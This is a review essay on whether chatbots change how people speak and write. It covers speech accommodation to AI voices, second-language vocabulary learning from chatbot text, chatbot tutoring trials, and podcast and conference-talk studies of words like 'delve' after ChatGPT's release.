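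Most of these results concern loudness, pitch and speed, which everyone changes many times a day. A speaker can slow down for a virtual tutor without pronouncing any vowels differently. Raveh, Steiner and colleagues (2018) studied pronunciation in *Studying Mutual Phonetic Influence with a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue System*, using recordings from an experiment in which German speakers had repeated sentences containing pronunciations unlike their own. For example, the vowel in "Gerät" ("device") has two common pronunciations, and each person heard the one they didn't normally use.

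Raveh and colleagues played these recordings into a computer dialogue system, which classified each vowel. About 27% of the speakers switched to the other vowel in at least 90% of their sentences, 23% switched in 10% or fewer, and the other half fell in between. The system only analysed old recordings of people repeating sentences, so the result shows how much speakers differ but not how they would behave in a conversation with a machine.

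In *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent* (July 2026), Mehlman, Zareno and colleagues studied groups of two to six people talking to an animated alien visiting Earth. The alien asked about their lives at school or university, and a hidden human operator chose each of its lines from a script. The researchers recorded 30 sessions with young adults and 10 with families whose children were aged 8 to 14. Each session lasted about 8 to 12 minutes.

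Adults who answered the same question sounded more alike in pitch, loudness and emotional tone than they did when answering different questions. Family members matched one another in emotional tone but not in pitch or loudness. Some of this similarity may come from the question itself, since a funny one would make everybody sound livelier. Neither group matched the alien in this way.

Mehlman and colleagues also compared the first five questions of each session with the last five. The adults' speech became no more like the alien's. The children's did on one measure, which uses a speech-recognition model to turn speech into a list of numbers that the researchers think mainly reflects meaning. The children's loudness moved further from the alien's, because they got louder during the session and its voice didn't change. The researchers think the children were growing more confident. Earlier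 work by Rachel Coulston and colleagues found children matching the loudness of animated characters, so results from one machine may not carry over to another.

The alien always asked the questions and the people always answered, so the people had little reason to sound like it. The adults were mostly strangers, which may have given them a social reason to match one another, but they had no such reason to match a cartoon alien. Accommodation theory would predict this result. Someone who talks to a chatbot alone every evening and becomes fond of it might have more reason to match its speech.

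### A special way of talking to devices

People also speak differently to machines than to other people, and this has little to do with copying the machine. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024), 117 adults and children aged 7 to 12 talked to Alexa and to a human experimenter. Alexa and the experimenter followed the same script, which included deliberate mistakes such as saying they weren't sure whether they had heard "bead" or "beat".

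Participants spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to Alexa. Children raised their pitch more than adults did, and raised it further when Alexa misheard them. People make the same changes in a noisy room, so the most likely explanation is that speakers expected Alexa to have trouble understanding them. Children have good reason to expect this, since in one study that Cohn and colleagues cite, a voice assistant responded correctly to only half of the questions from children aged 5 to 10. The children in the new experiment were no more likely than the adults to think Alexa seemed like a real person, so a greater tendency to treat it as human doesn't explain why they raised their pitch more.

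People adjust differently when they type. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, and 5.3% higher for grammar, than messages to chatbots. People seem to speak more carefully than usual to a device that might mishear them, but type less carefully to a chatbot that can interpret sloppy typing and won't be offended.

A speech habit tied to one kind of listener may not lead to lasting change in how a person talks to others. A child who talks slowly and in a high voice to Alexa can still speak normally to a friend. Similarly, someone might use a pronunciation picked up from a chatbot only when talking to chatbots. Studies of voice chatbots therefore need recordings of users talking to other people, just as the *Big Brother* study needed recordings from the diary room.

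### The case that interactive voices will do more than television

Székely and colleagues argue that AI voices could influence habitual speech on an unprecedented scale. Every voice has an accent, an intonation and a style, which listeners associate with particular kinds of people. Users adjust their speech towards machines during conversation, and if the change-by-accommodation model is right, these adjustments could accumulate and become lasting. If television can affect speech even though viewers can't reply, a voice that users can talk with should have more influence. Székely and colleagues add that companies or political movements could exploit this by choosing voices that encourage people to sound like members of a certain group.

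Experiments support only the claim that people adjust their speech during conversation, and even there Mehlman and colleagues found very little adjustment. Székely and colleagues say nobody knows whether these adjustments carry over into speech outside the interaction. The claim that television can change how people speak depends mostly on the Glasgow correlations. No experiment seems to have compared the lasting effects of a television voice and an interactive one on speech.

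Székely and colleagues suggest that AI's prestige will increase its influence, as prestige does with borrowed words. But in the research that Cohn and colleagues review, adults rated synthetic voices as poorer communicators than human ones. Those voices were older, and recent ones sound much more natural, so their prestige may be growing. Székely and colleagues also expect chatbots that adapt to their users to strengthen accommodation. But a voice that moved towards a Glaswegian user's accent would expose her to more Glaswegian, much as a text chatbot reinforces the user's own nouns by repeating them.

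Blevins found that people match ChatGPT's wording about as much as they match other people's, but *Mind the Style* (2026), which used a short navigation task, found little sign that users adopted a chatbot's style. Both studies looked at text and neither measured pronunciation, so they can't replace evidence from speech.

A few researchers have already had people use a voice chatbot repeatedly over several days. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants used a chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Some used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which the researchers had instructed to be either lively and emotional or formal and neutral. The study measured psychological and social effects, but not changes in how participants spoke.

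A similar study could test the argument with little extra equipment. Székely and colleagues point out that speech synthesis now lets researchers change a single feature of a voice, such as its pitch or speaking rate. They can also reproduce a group's way of speaking from as little as ten minutes of recordings. Researchers could randomly give people one of two voices that differ in a single pronunciation, then record them talking to friends on several days before and after a few months of use. A third group could only listen to the same voice reading aloud. If the people who talked to the voice changed their speech more than those who only listened, and kept the change when talking to friends, that would be the first direct evidence that interactive voices influence everyday speech more than broadcast ones.

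## How much exposure does a second-language learner need before using a new feature?

Nearly everyone in the picture game already knew both "mug" and "cup", so the chatbot only had to influence which one they chose. Someone learning English as a second language (any language learned after the first) may never have met "delve" or "intricate", and has to learn what such a word means and how to use it before it can become a habit. Linguists have spent decades counting how often learners need to meet new words, and their counts give a rough idea of how much chatbot reading it might take to have an effect.

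### What turns input into ability

Linguists call the language that a learner hears or reads *input*. In the 1980s the linguist Stephen Krashen argued that people acquire a language by understanding input slightly beyond their current level, and that the ability to speak follows without practice in speaking. If he is right, someone who reads a chatbot's answers purely for information should gradually acquire the language in them.

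Merrill Swain, a Canadian linguist, challenged this view with evidence from English-speaking children who took their school lessons in French. After years of lessons, they understood French very well but still made many grammatical mistakes when they spoke or wrote it. Swain concluded that learners also need to produce language, partly because trying to say something shows them what they can't yet say.

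Richard Schmidt argued in 1990 that learners have to consciously notice a form before they can learn it. He had kept a diary while learning Portuguese in Brazil, and the forms he began to use were mostly ones he remembered noticing in other people's speech. Studies of reading give the idea some support. According to Webb, Uchihara and Yanagisawa (2023), in *How effective is second language incidental vocabulary learning?*, learners who pay more attention to an unknown word while reading are more likely to learn it. But paying attention to a word isn't quite the same as being aware that you have learned something about it.

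Schmidt's claim is about noticing a word such as "mug", so it is consistent with the picture game, where hardly anyone spotted the pattern in the chatbot's words, such as its never saying "cup". A learner could notice "intricate", look it up and start using it without realising that her chatbot uses it far more often than people do.

Michael Long argued that the best input comes from conversation. When a learner doesn't understand, her partner rephrases, and when she makes a mistake, her partner's reaction may show her the right form when she needs it. *A Meta-Analysis and Meta-Regression of Incidental Second Language Word Learning* (De Vos, Schriefers and Lemhöfer, 2018) combined 32 studies of people learning words from speech and found that interactive tasks were more efficient than others. Unlike articles and emails, chatbots can rephrase endlessly. But they understand faulty English so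 well that users may seldom have to correct it.

Nick Ellis emphasizes frequency. In his account, learners unconsciously track how often they meet each word and which words appear together, and every encounter strengthens the memory a little. This is entrenchment applied to a second language. Ellis accepts that learners may first have to notice a new form, after which repetition can strengthen their memory of it without their awareness. Even then, repetition doesn't guarantee that they will learn the form, because habits from the first language often persist in accents and phrasing.

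These theories lead to different expectations about chatbots. Krashen's suggests that learners only need to understand a chatbot's answers, while Long's suggests that they learn more from chatting than from reading the same text in a colleague's report. If Ellis is right, learning a word depends mostly on how often the learner meets it, in a chatbot's answers or elsewhere. Schmidt's theory implies that people who read the same answers will learn very different amounts, because some skim past the unfamiliar words.

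### Recognising a word is easier than producing it

A learner can understand a word and still never use it. Batia Laufer and Zahava Goldstein ranked four kinds of vocabulary test by difficulty in 2004. In the easiest, learners choose a word's meaning from several options, and in the hardest, they are given the meaning and have to supply the word. Only the hardest resembles what a writer does when she uses "delve" unaided.

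Webb and colleagues combined 24 studies, with 2,771 people in total, in which learners read, listened to or watched something for its content, without knowing that a vocabulary test would follow. The table shows what share of the unfamiliar words they learned, after subtracting any gains by people who never saw or heard the words. The later tests took place about a month afterwards on average.

| What the test asks for | Learned, first test | Learned, later test |
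|---|---|---|
| Recognising the word's form | 18% | 6% |
| Choosing its meaning | 15% | 17% |
| Explaining or translating it | 9% | 12% |
| Producing the word from its meaning | no studies | no studies |

Two of the figures are higher on the later test. Webb and colleagues suspect that taking the first test taught learners some of the words, so the learners probably didn't keep learning on their own. The figures from the later test are also less certain, because only a few studies included one.

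The last row matters most for uptake. Webb and colleagues looked for studies that asked learners to produce the words, but none met their criteria. So there is a reasonable estimate of how many words people learn to understand by reading, but not of how many they start to use, which is presumably fewer. Even when people study words deliberately, they can give the meaning of only about 39% of them on later tests.

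Learners also gained much more from stories than from informational texts (1.43 against 0.61 standard deviations), and more from texts written for learners than from texts written for native speakers (1.56 against 0.71). Most chatbot answers are explanations, which is the less helpful kind of text, although a learner can ask for simpler wording. But people who met the words over several sessions remembered far more on later tests than people who met them all in one, and someone who uses a chatbot every day gets that spacing without trying.

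### How much repetition helps

*The Effects of Repetition on Incidental Vocabulary Learning* (Uchihara, Webb and Yanagisawa, 2019) combined 45 results from 26 studies with 1,918 learners. It found an average correlation of 0.34 between how many times learners encountered a word and how well they learned it (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Repetition clearly helps, but differences in the number of encounters accounted for only about 12% of the variation in learning (0.34 squared).

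The strength of the relationship between repetition and word learning also varied from study to study. It depended on the learners' age, existing vocabulary and engagement, and on whether they met the words in one session or several, had visual support such as pictures, or expected a comprehension test. The type of vocabulary test and the range of repetitions that researchers compared also made a difference. Older learners benefited more from repetition than younger ones. Repetition mattered more when researchers used invented words, which suggests that it may matter less for real words that learners partly know.

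*Learning English through out-of-school exposure* (De Wilde, Brysbaert and Eyckmans, 2019) concludes from earlier research that learners typically begin to pick up a word from reading after eight or more occurrences in a text. When the word comes with a recording and a picture, fewer encounters can be enough, and even two have helped. The first few encounters also seem to help more than later ones. Eight is therefore a rough guide to when learning from plain text begins, and it refers mainly to understanding a word rather than using it.

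### An illustrative year of chatbot reading

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how quickly a chatbot could supply eight encounters. Suppose that a learner reads 2,000 words of chatbot text a day. This would take eight minutes at 250 words a minute, a typical speed for college students according to Contractor and Reyes, and somewhat longer in a second language. In a year, she would read

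2,000 × 365 = 730,000 words.

Suppose also that the chatbot uses a particular word 100 times per million words, while people use it 5 times per million. She would meet it

730,000 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 73 times

in the chatbot's text, but only about 4 times in the same amount of human writing. The table repeats the calculation for lighter and heavier readers.

| Words read per day | Encounters per year, chatbot text | Encounters per year, human text | Days to reach 8 encounters, chatbot text |
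|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18 | 1 | 160 |
| 2,000 | 73 | 4 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 183 | 9 | 16 |

Someone who reads 2,000 words of human text a day would need more than two years to meet the word eight times. The assumed rate of 100 per million in chatbot text is high but not absurd. Juzek and Ward measured 51.4 uses of "nuanced" per million words in one version of Llama, and at that rate the same reader would meet the word about 38 times a year.

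Most people who use chatbots also read text written by people. If a word appears about 100 times per million words in chatbot text and 5 times per million in human writing, a learner who reads 2,000 words of each every day would meet it about 77 times a year. The chatbot would account for 73 of those encounters, or 95%. A native speaker can also judge how common the word is from decades of earlier conversation and reading, but a beginner has very little experience to draw on.

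The comparison with eight encounters is only approximate, because most of that research used a single text or session. In the example, the encounters come about five days apart on average. This spacing helps memory once a reader has partly learned a word, but it leaves time to forget the word after the first few encounters. Real encounters also come in clusters, so "delve" might appear three times in an afternoon of questions about history and then not for a month. The reader may also skip the sentence containing it.

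Even if the learner needed ten times as many encounters to start using a word as to start understanding it, she would reach the required 80 in about 13 months. The tenfold ratio is also invented, since nobody has a good estimate. A regular user therefore probably meets the words a chatbot favours most often enough to start using them. Whether she does probably depends more on whether she notices them and has occasions to say or write them.

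### Learning English from games and videos

Children in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, show how much people can learn from exposure outside school. Their English lessons begin only at 12 or 13, but they often encounter English in games, songs and television programmes. De Wilde and colleagues tested 780 children aged 10 to 12 who had not had English lessons and didn't speak English with their parents, and compared their results with A2, a level at which learners can manage simple exchanges on familiar subjects. Flemish schools expect pupils to reach A2 after a year or two of lessons.

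A quarter of the children had already reached A2 in listening, 14% in speaking, and 10% in reading and writing. Others knew almost nothing, and half scored 5 or less out of 20 in speaking.

The children also took a vocabulary test in which they heard a word and chose one of four pictures. They averaged 78 out of 120, but 54 of the words were similar to their Dutch equivalents. On the other 66, they averaged 34. After correcting for random guessing, which gets a quarter of the answers right, the children knew about 35% of those 66 words.

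The children who used English on social media, spoke it or played games in it tended to have the best results. These activities all involve responding to other people or to a game. Almost all the children heard English songs every day, but those who listened more did no better once the researchers took the other activities into account. Exposure alone evidently wasn't enough, which fits Long's and Swain's theories better than Krashen's. Chatbot users, like social media users, have to write something to get an answer, but they can write in their first language or type only a few words.

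It isn't clear that gaming and social media caused the better results, because children who already know some English may enjoy English games more. Vanessa De Wilde later followed 81 of the children for six years in *Adolescent learners' L2 English vocabulary knowledge and contact with extramural English* (De Wilde, 2025). Gaming, social media and reading predicted larger vocabularies, while television with Dutch subtitles predicted smaller ones. Vocabulary also seemed to affect how learners spent their time, since those with larger vocabularies later spent less time on games and subtitled television. Different activities may therefore help at different stages.

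Sigurjónsdóttir, Nowenstein and colleagues (2020) examined whether exposure to English also affects the first language of children in Iceland. For *Contact without Contact*, they surveyed the families of 724 children aged 3 to 12 and tested 106 of the children in person. According to their parents, the tested children spent about 90 minutes a day on English, mostly listening or reading. English made up about 14% of the language they heard, read, spoke or wrote. Children with a higher share of English had larger English vocabularies, but their Icelandic vocabularies were no smaller. In the larger survey, children's interest in English predicted their English vocabulary better than the amount of English they heard or used.

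*Language acquisition in the digital age* (2021) reports some differences in the use of the Icelandic subjunctive, a verb form for things like wishes and reported speech, as well as shorter utterances and fewer different words in recordings of the children's Icelandic. But the overall effects were small. If chatbots work like games and videos in this respect, children who chat with one in English would mostly learn English, and any chatbot habits they picked up would be more likely to appear in their English than in their first language.

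### From a partner's sentence to the learner's own

A partner's grammar can also prime second-language speakers. In a study published in 2006, Kim McDonough had learners of English talk with a partner who followed a script, much as Branigan and colleagues had done with native speakers. The learners tended to reuse the "to" pattern for giving ("gave an apple to the teacher") but not the alternative ("gave the teacher an apple"), possibly because the alternative was still too unfamiliar to them. Priming can make learners more likely to choose a pattern they already use, but it may do little for one they haven't yet mastered.

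McDonough and Alison Mackey then studied learners in Thailand over several weeks. The learners talked with more advanced speakers whose scripts contained difficult kinds of English questions. Those who copied the question patterns more often were more likely to ask more advanced questions on later tests. This suggests that copying helps people learn, but the quickest learners may simply have been the most able to copy.

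The closest classroom parallel to reading a chatbot's revision is comparing one's own writing with a better version. In some lessons, the better version is a *model text*, a fluent writer's response to the same prompt. In others, the teacher rewrites the learner's draft to say the same thing in natural English, which linguists call a *reformulation*. A chatbot produces something very similar when asked to improve a paragraph.

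In a study Osamu Hanaoka published in 2007, 37 Japanese college students wrote a story about a picture and noted any problems they had while writing. They then compared their stories with two model stories by native speakers, rewrote their own without the models, and rewrote them again some weeks later. They mostly noticed vocabulary. They were more likely to use a word from the models, and to keep using it, if it solved a problem they had noticed in their own writing.

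By the same logic, a learner who has struggled to express an idea and then sees ChatGPT's phrase for it has a good chance of remembering the phrase. Someone who pastes in a rough draft without struggling over it has much less reason to look at how the wording changed. This may partly explain why Contractor and Reyes found that students who had ChatGPT write for them kept none of their advantage a week later.

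A clean rewrite also doesn't show learners what changed. In another experiment from 2007, Rebecca Sachs and Charlene Polio gave some learners their own text with corrections marked on it, and others a reformulated version to compare with their original. Both groups revised more accurately than learners who got no feedback, and those with marked corrections did best. Chatbots usually return a clean version unless the user asks for a list of changes, so this format may be a poor way to teach the phrases they supply.

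Hanaoka's students wrote about the same picture each time, and Sachs and Polio's learners revised the same text. These experiments therefore show that learners can reuse words from a better version, but not that they use those words when writing about something else.

### Chatbots as language tutors

Learners were practising with conversational programs long before ChatGPT. In *Dialogue-based computer-assisted language learning systems for second language speaking development*, Hou and Min (2025) combined 16 studies of such programs and found that they improved learners' speaking by an average of 0.61 standard deviations. Their search ended in May 2023, and most of the programs followed rules rather than using generative AI.

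*Hype or hope?* (Wang, Bibauw and colleagues, 2026) covered 67 studies from 2011 to 2025, with 4,544 learners, and also found an average gain of 0.61. The gain was 0.64 for chatbots based on large language models, but the type of technology made no significant difference. Learners seem to have gained nearly as much from rule-based programs, which don't write like ChatGPT. Most of the benefit probably comes from practising, so better scores alone don't show that learners have picked up a chatbot's way of writing.

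Other reviews have found similar results. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Enhance Language Learning?*, an April 2026 meta-analysis of 23 studies, found that generative AI beat traditional methods by 0.62 standard deviations. *Can generative AI really improve language learning?* reports large gains in areas including writing quality and vocabulary across 51 studies. These figures are high compared with the average of 0.19 in the 14 experiments on AI and learning that Contractor and Reyes collected. Chatbots may be especially good for practising a language, but weak study designs could also explain part of the gap.

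Some of the gains may also disappear when the learner works without the tool. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) examines secondary-school pupils who wrote in English with the help of language models. More advanced models raised weaker pupils' marks and the variety of their vocabulary, which Susanto and colleagues warn can mask the pupils' real ability. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* describes a randomised experiment in which 117 writers worked with ChatGPT, a human expert, a checklist tool or no help. The ChatGPT group wrote the best essays but didn't learn correspondingly more about the subject.

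Testing learners without the chatbot gives better evidence of what they have learned. In a 2025 experiment in Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues offered secondary-school pupils after-school English sessions where teachers guided their use of the chatbot Microsoft Copilot. These pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than others on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The sessions combined a chatbot, a teacher and extra study time, so the chatbot's own contribution is unclear.

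*Generative AI and Oral Proficiency* (Mousazadeh, 2026) compared 190 learners in Iran who practised speaking English with ChatGPT and another 190 who did the same tasks with human partners. Both groups had three half-hour sessions a week for eight weeks. Learners were interviewed before and after, and raters who didn't know which group a learner belonged to gave marks out of 20. The ChatGPT group improved by 2.35 points and the human-partner group by 0.50.

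The difference is striking, but the evidence is weak. Mousazadeh did not assign learners randomly or test them again after a delay. ChatGPT also corrected mistakes immediately, while the human partners were fellow learners who often couldn't. The numbers are also inconsistent, since the abstract gives the ChatGPT group's average gain as 2.90, but the women in that group, who improved most, gained only 2.50.

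Wang and colleagues found larger effects in studies with delayed tests (0.92) than in studies with immediate ones (0.58). It's unlikely that learners kept improving after they stopped practising. More likely, the studies with delayed tests differed in other ways. Effects were also about 2.5 times as large when the test used the same mode as the practice, such as a speaking test after spoken practice. As with Kaschak's sentence patterns, what a learner picks up while typing may not carry over into speech.

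None of these trials of language learners appears to have checked whether unaided speech or writing became more like a chatbot's. Among studies of student writing, *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) comes closest. Essays by students with unlimited access to a language model were somewhat more similar to model-written text than essays by students with limited access, with similarity scores of 0.55 and 0.44. But the students had the model available while they wrote, so they may have inserted its text directly, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes tested unaided essays, but their students weren't specifically language learners.

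Ordinary language tests can't settle the matter, because they aren't designed to penalise chatbot style. One of the five marks in Mousazadeh's interviews was for vocabulary, so a learner who had picked up "intricate" from ChatGPT might well have scored higher for using it. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from learners adopting words typical of chatbots. Mousazadeh transcribed the interviews from before and after the eight weeks. Counting such words in those transcripts, and comparing the results with those of the group that practised with people, would be a simple first test of whether learners had picked them up.

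## Has spoken English changed since ChatGPT was released?

Experiments show that a chatbot can change a few hundred people's choice of words for a few minutes. Linguists need recordings of many speakers from before and after ChatGPT's release to find out whether spoken English has changed more widely. They have mostly used podcasts and conference talks, which are public, dated and plentiful. A podcast guest can't paste text into an unplanned answer, so if she says "meticulous", the word is part of her own vocabulary, wherever she learned it.

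### Finding speech that nobody scripted

Yakura and colleagues, who ran the mug-and-cup experiment, also did the largest study of podcasts. The 2026 version starts with 1,407,131 English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking in a ten-minute excerpt from the middle.

That removed monologues but not interviews read from a script, so they also trained a program to recognise spontaneous speech. Three people who didn't know the purpose of the study listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how scripted each one sounded, based only on signs such as filler words, hesitations and self-corrections. The program learned from their ratings and was right about 90% of the time on episodes it hadn't been trained on. This screening left 824,634 episodes, with 737,083 hours of talk.

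Yakura and colleagues transcribed every episode with the same software, because a switch between transcription systems in late 2022 could have looked like a change in how people talk. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly becomes more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube changed its system. They also used a language model to discard irrelevant meanings, so that a count of the adjective "swift" would not include Taylor Swift, a programming language or a banking network.

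### Building a stand-in for "delve"

Word use changes all the time, so a simple comparison of 2022 with 2024 is weak evidence of ChatGPT's effect. Researchers need to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never been released. Yakura and colleagues estimate this with the *synthetic control method*, which economists and political scientists developed to study events that happen only once.

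The best-known use of the synthetic control method is in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, in which Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller studied a tobacco-control programme that California adopted in 1988. They compared California with a "synthetic California", an average of other states weighted so that its cigarette sales matched California's before the programme began. By 2000, annual sales per person were about 26 packs lower in California than in the synthetic version.

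Yakura and colleagues treat "delve" as California and other words as the other states. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each month, they calculate the share of episodes in which somebody says "delve", "delves" or "delving", and take its logarithm.
2. They remove words that ChatGPT is likely to have affected. These include the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less. They also remove the half of the vocabulary that ChatGPT most over- or underuses when it edits text.
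3. From the rest, they pick the 100 words whose frequencies moved most like that of "delve" over the six years before the release.
4. A computer finds the mixture of these words that tracked "delve" most closely during those six years. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
5. Keeping the weights fixed, they calculate the mixture's frequency after the release and compare it with the actual frequency of "delve".

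In symbols, the control for month *t* is

control(*t*) = *w*₁*y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*y*₂(*t*) + … + *w*₁₀₀*y*₁₀₀(*t*)

where each *y* is the logarithm of one word's frequency and each *w* is its weight. For science and technology podcasts, the mixture was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", and six other words made up nearly all the rest. If "arc" doubled in frequency and the others stayed the same, the control would rise by about 18%, since 2 to the power of 0.236 is about 1.18.

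These words were deliberately chosen to have little to do with delving. A control word only needs to have risen and fallen in use as "delve" did, and ChatGPT might also change how often people use a close synonym. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, an earlier version of the study built its controls from synonyms such as "examine" and "explore". The 2026 version excludes the closest synonyms.

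### Pretending that other words were affected

A word's frequency will always drift from its control to some extent, so Yakura and colleagues use a *placebo test* to check how far ordinary words drift. They take each of the 100 control words in turn, pretend that ChatGPT favours it, and build a control for it from the others. For every word, they then divide the average squared gap after ChatGPT's release by the average squared gap before it.

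For "delve" in science and technology podcasts, this ratio was 4.18. None of the 100 placebo words had a ratio as high, which is usually reported as *p* = 1/101, or about 0.01. In each of four variations of the test, such as using only ten control words or not removing synonyms, at most four placebo words had a ratio as high as that of "delve".

They also tested whether the timing fits, using the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most. For each one, they fitted a line to the monthly gap between the word and its control, and allowed the line to bend at the release:

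gap(*t*) = α + β₁*t* + β₂(*t* − *T*)

The last term applies only after the release date *T*, so β₂ measures how much steeper the trend became. The researchers then repeated the estimate with *T* moved to other months. For 28 false dates at least 18 months before ChatGPT's release, the average β₂ was 0.0004, which is practically zero, compared with 0.033 at the true date.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The procedure chose the control words because they followed each favoured word up to November 2022, so the gaps before then were bound to be small and fairly flat. Yakura and colleagues seem to have moved the date without rebuilding the controls. A stricter test would use a false release date in late 2019, build the controls only from data before that date, and check whether the favoured words then rose relative to them.

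### Which words rose, and in which podcasts

The table shows how far "delve" stood above its control 13 to 18 months after the release. The last column, calculated from the published *p*-values, shows how many placebo words out of 100 did at least as well.

| Podcast category | "Delve" compared with its control | 95% interval | Placebo words that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | +22% to +63% | 0 |
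| Education | +32% | −5% to +75% | 5 |
| Business | +31% | 0% to +67% | 3 |
| Mixed sample of all subjects | +9% | −15% to +32% | 21 |
| Sports | −7% | −40% to +41% | 66 |

The rise is clear in science and technology, likely in education and business, and absent in sports. In the mixed sample, which is the closest here to general English conversation, the rise is small enough to be due to chance. These differences between fields are what one would expect if the word spread from the people who encountered ChatGPT's prose first. Use of "delve" later fell back below its control, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up.

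Yakura and colleagues then applied the method to 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most (the top 1%), 28 became more common relative to their controls after the release and 8 became less common. The statistical model's 95% range excluded zero for 13 of the rises and two of the falls. If rises and falls were equally likely and the words were independent of one another, 28 or more of the 36 would rise about six times in 10,000.

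The more ChatGPT favours a group of words, the more their use rose. The average β₂ was 0.030 for the top 1% of words, 0.025 for the top 2%, 0.015 for the top 5% and 0.004 for the whole vocabulary. When Yakura and colleagues randomly shuffled the words' scores, the average for the top 1% rarely exceeded 0.013. Leaving out "delve" lowered the unshuffled average for the top 1% only to 0.027. This pattern across groups is the best evidence in the study, because the ranking of words came from ChatGPT's edits to scientific abstracts and did not depend on what happened in podcasts.

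The typical rise was modest, though. An average β₂ of 0.030 means the words' use grew about 7% a year faster than expected, which adds up to about 11% after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report that the median word in the top 1% peaked at about 50% above its control. But random variation pushes peaks up, so 11% is a better guide to the average change over the first 18 months.

The words that ChatGPT rarely uses did not become less common in speech. This is expected if people pick up words by encountering them. Someone who reads a lot of chatbot text sees "delve" more often than before, but she still hears the words the chatbot rarely uses from other people.

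### The same shows before and after

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 popular American and British podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They took equal numbers of episodes of each show from before 2022 (mostly 2019 to 2021) and from 2023 to 2025. Using the same shows in both periods limits the risk that a change comes only from new programmes with a different sort of speaker.

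Anderson and colleagues looked for 34 words that had become much more common in written text since ChatGPT's release. Only 20 occurred at all, since most of the others are rare even in formal writing. Fourteen of the 20 became more common and six less common. Their use rose by a weighted average of about 23%, which would seldom happen by chance. As a baseline, the researchers also counted 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". Of these, 42 became more common and 45 less common, and the average change was about 3%, which could easily be chance.

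If podcast conversation had just become more formal or academic, the synonyms "investigate" and "examine" should have become more common as well, but they did not.

All seven words in the next table rose clearly relative to their controls in Yakura and colleagues' science and technology podcasts, but they went in different directions in the 17 shows.

| Word | Uses per million words, before 2022 | Uses per million words, 2023–2025 | Change | Statistically significant? |
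|---|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | +141% | yes |
| boast | 0.82 | 1.98 | +140% | yes |
| meticulous | 0.46 | 1.03 | +126% | no |
| delve | 2.93 | 4.30 | +47% | no |
| showcase | 1.37 | 1.46 | +6% | no |
| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | −25% | yes |
| groundbreaking | 3.20 | 1.89 | −41% | no |

The two studies agree well on "delve", "boast" and "surpass" but not on "crucial" or "groundbreaking", partly because they measure different things. A word that was already declining can become less common and still be used more than its control predicts. The later episodes also run into 2025, when "delve" was already becoming less common. And with only 17 shows, a few talkative guests could affect the results.

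Anderson and colleagues balanced the number of episodes but not their length. Lex Fridman's long interviews, many of them with technologists, supply about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one. If his guests say "surpass" more than other people do, the word's average frequency would rise even if nobody had changed how they talk.

### Conference talks

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared what researchers write with what they say, using more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from three machine-learning conferences. They tracked eight words that earlier work had linked to ChatGPT: "significant", "crucial", "effectively", "additionally", "comprehensive", "enhance", "capabilities" and "valuable".

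For comparison, they ranked all the words by frequency and replaced each of the eight with the word a fixed number of places higher or lower. Repeating this for every distance up to 250 places gave about 500 groups of similarly common words. At one of the conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning, the eight words had risen far more than a typical group in 2024 compared with 2021 and 2022, both in abstracts (3.4 standard deviations above the average group) and in talks (5.8).

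The rise was smaller in the talks than in the abstracts. It is larger for talks when measured in standard deviations, but only because the comparison groups varied less there. Automatic detectors of machine-written text showed no significant difference between earlier and later talks.

These talks are weaker evidence of uptake than podcasts, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, because speakers may have used chatbots to prepare their slides or notes. A presenter who reads "comprehensive" off a slide may be repeating a word that ChatGPT put there. The same problem affects Yakura and colleagues' second set of recordings, 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, in which "delve" also rose well above its control. Speakers repeating chatbot text could account for most of the change in the talks.

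### A few more words in a million

Percentages make these changes sound larger than they are. In the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" rose from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words. At a conversational speed of about 150 words a minute, a listener would have heard it once in about 38 hours before ChatGPT's release and once in about 26 hours afterwards. The collection contains roughly 30 uses from the earlier period and 50 from the later one, which explains why the 47% rise isn't statistically significant. By comparison, the word occurred about 22 times per million words in 2024 in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

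The typical word on the list became more common, but combined use of the 20 words rose only 4%, from about 214 to about 223 uses per million words. Most of that rise comes from "align", which Anderson and colleagues suspect became more common because people were talking about aligning AI with human values. Without it, the increase is about 1%. The average increase of 23% is much higher because it gives a rare word like "surpass" more than half the weight of a common one like "potential", and use of several of the common words fell.

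### Did ChatGPT cause the rise?

Yakura and colleagues write that their analysis "causally links" the shift to ChatGPT's release. Juzek, who worked on Anderson and colleagues' study of 17 podcasts, told Florida State University (2025) that it was "premature to claim causation". Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' methods. Only Yakura and colleagues estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, and the quality of that estimate is open to question.

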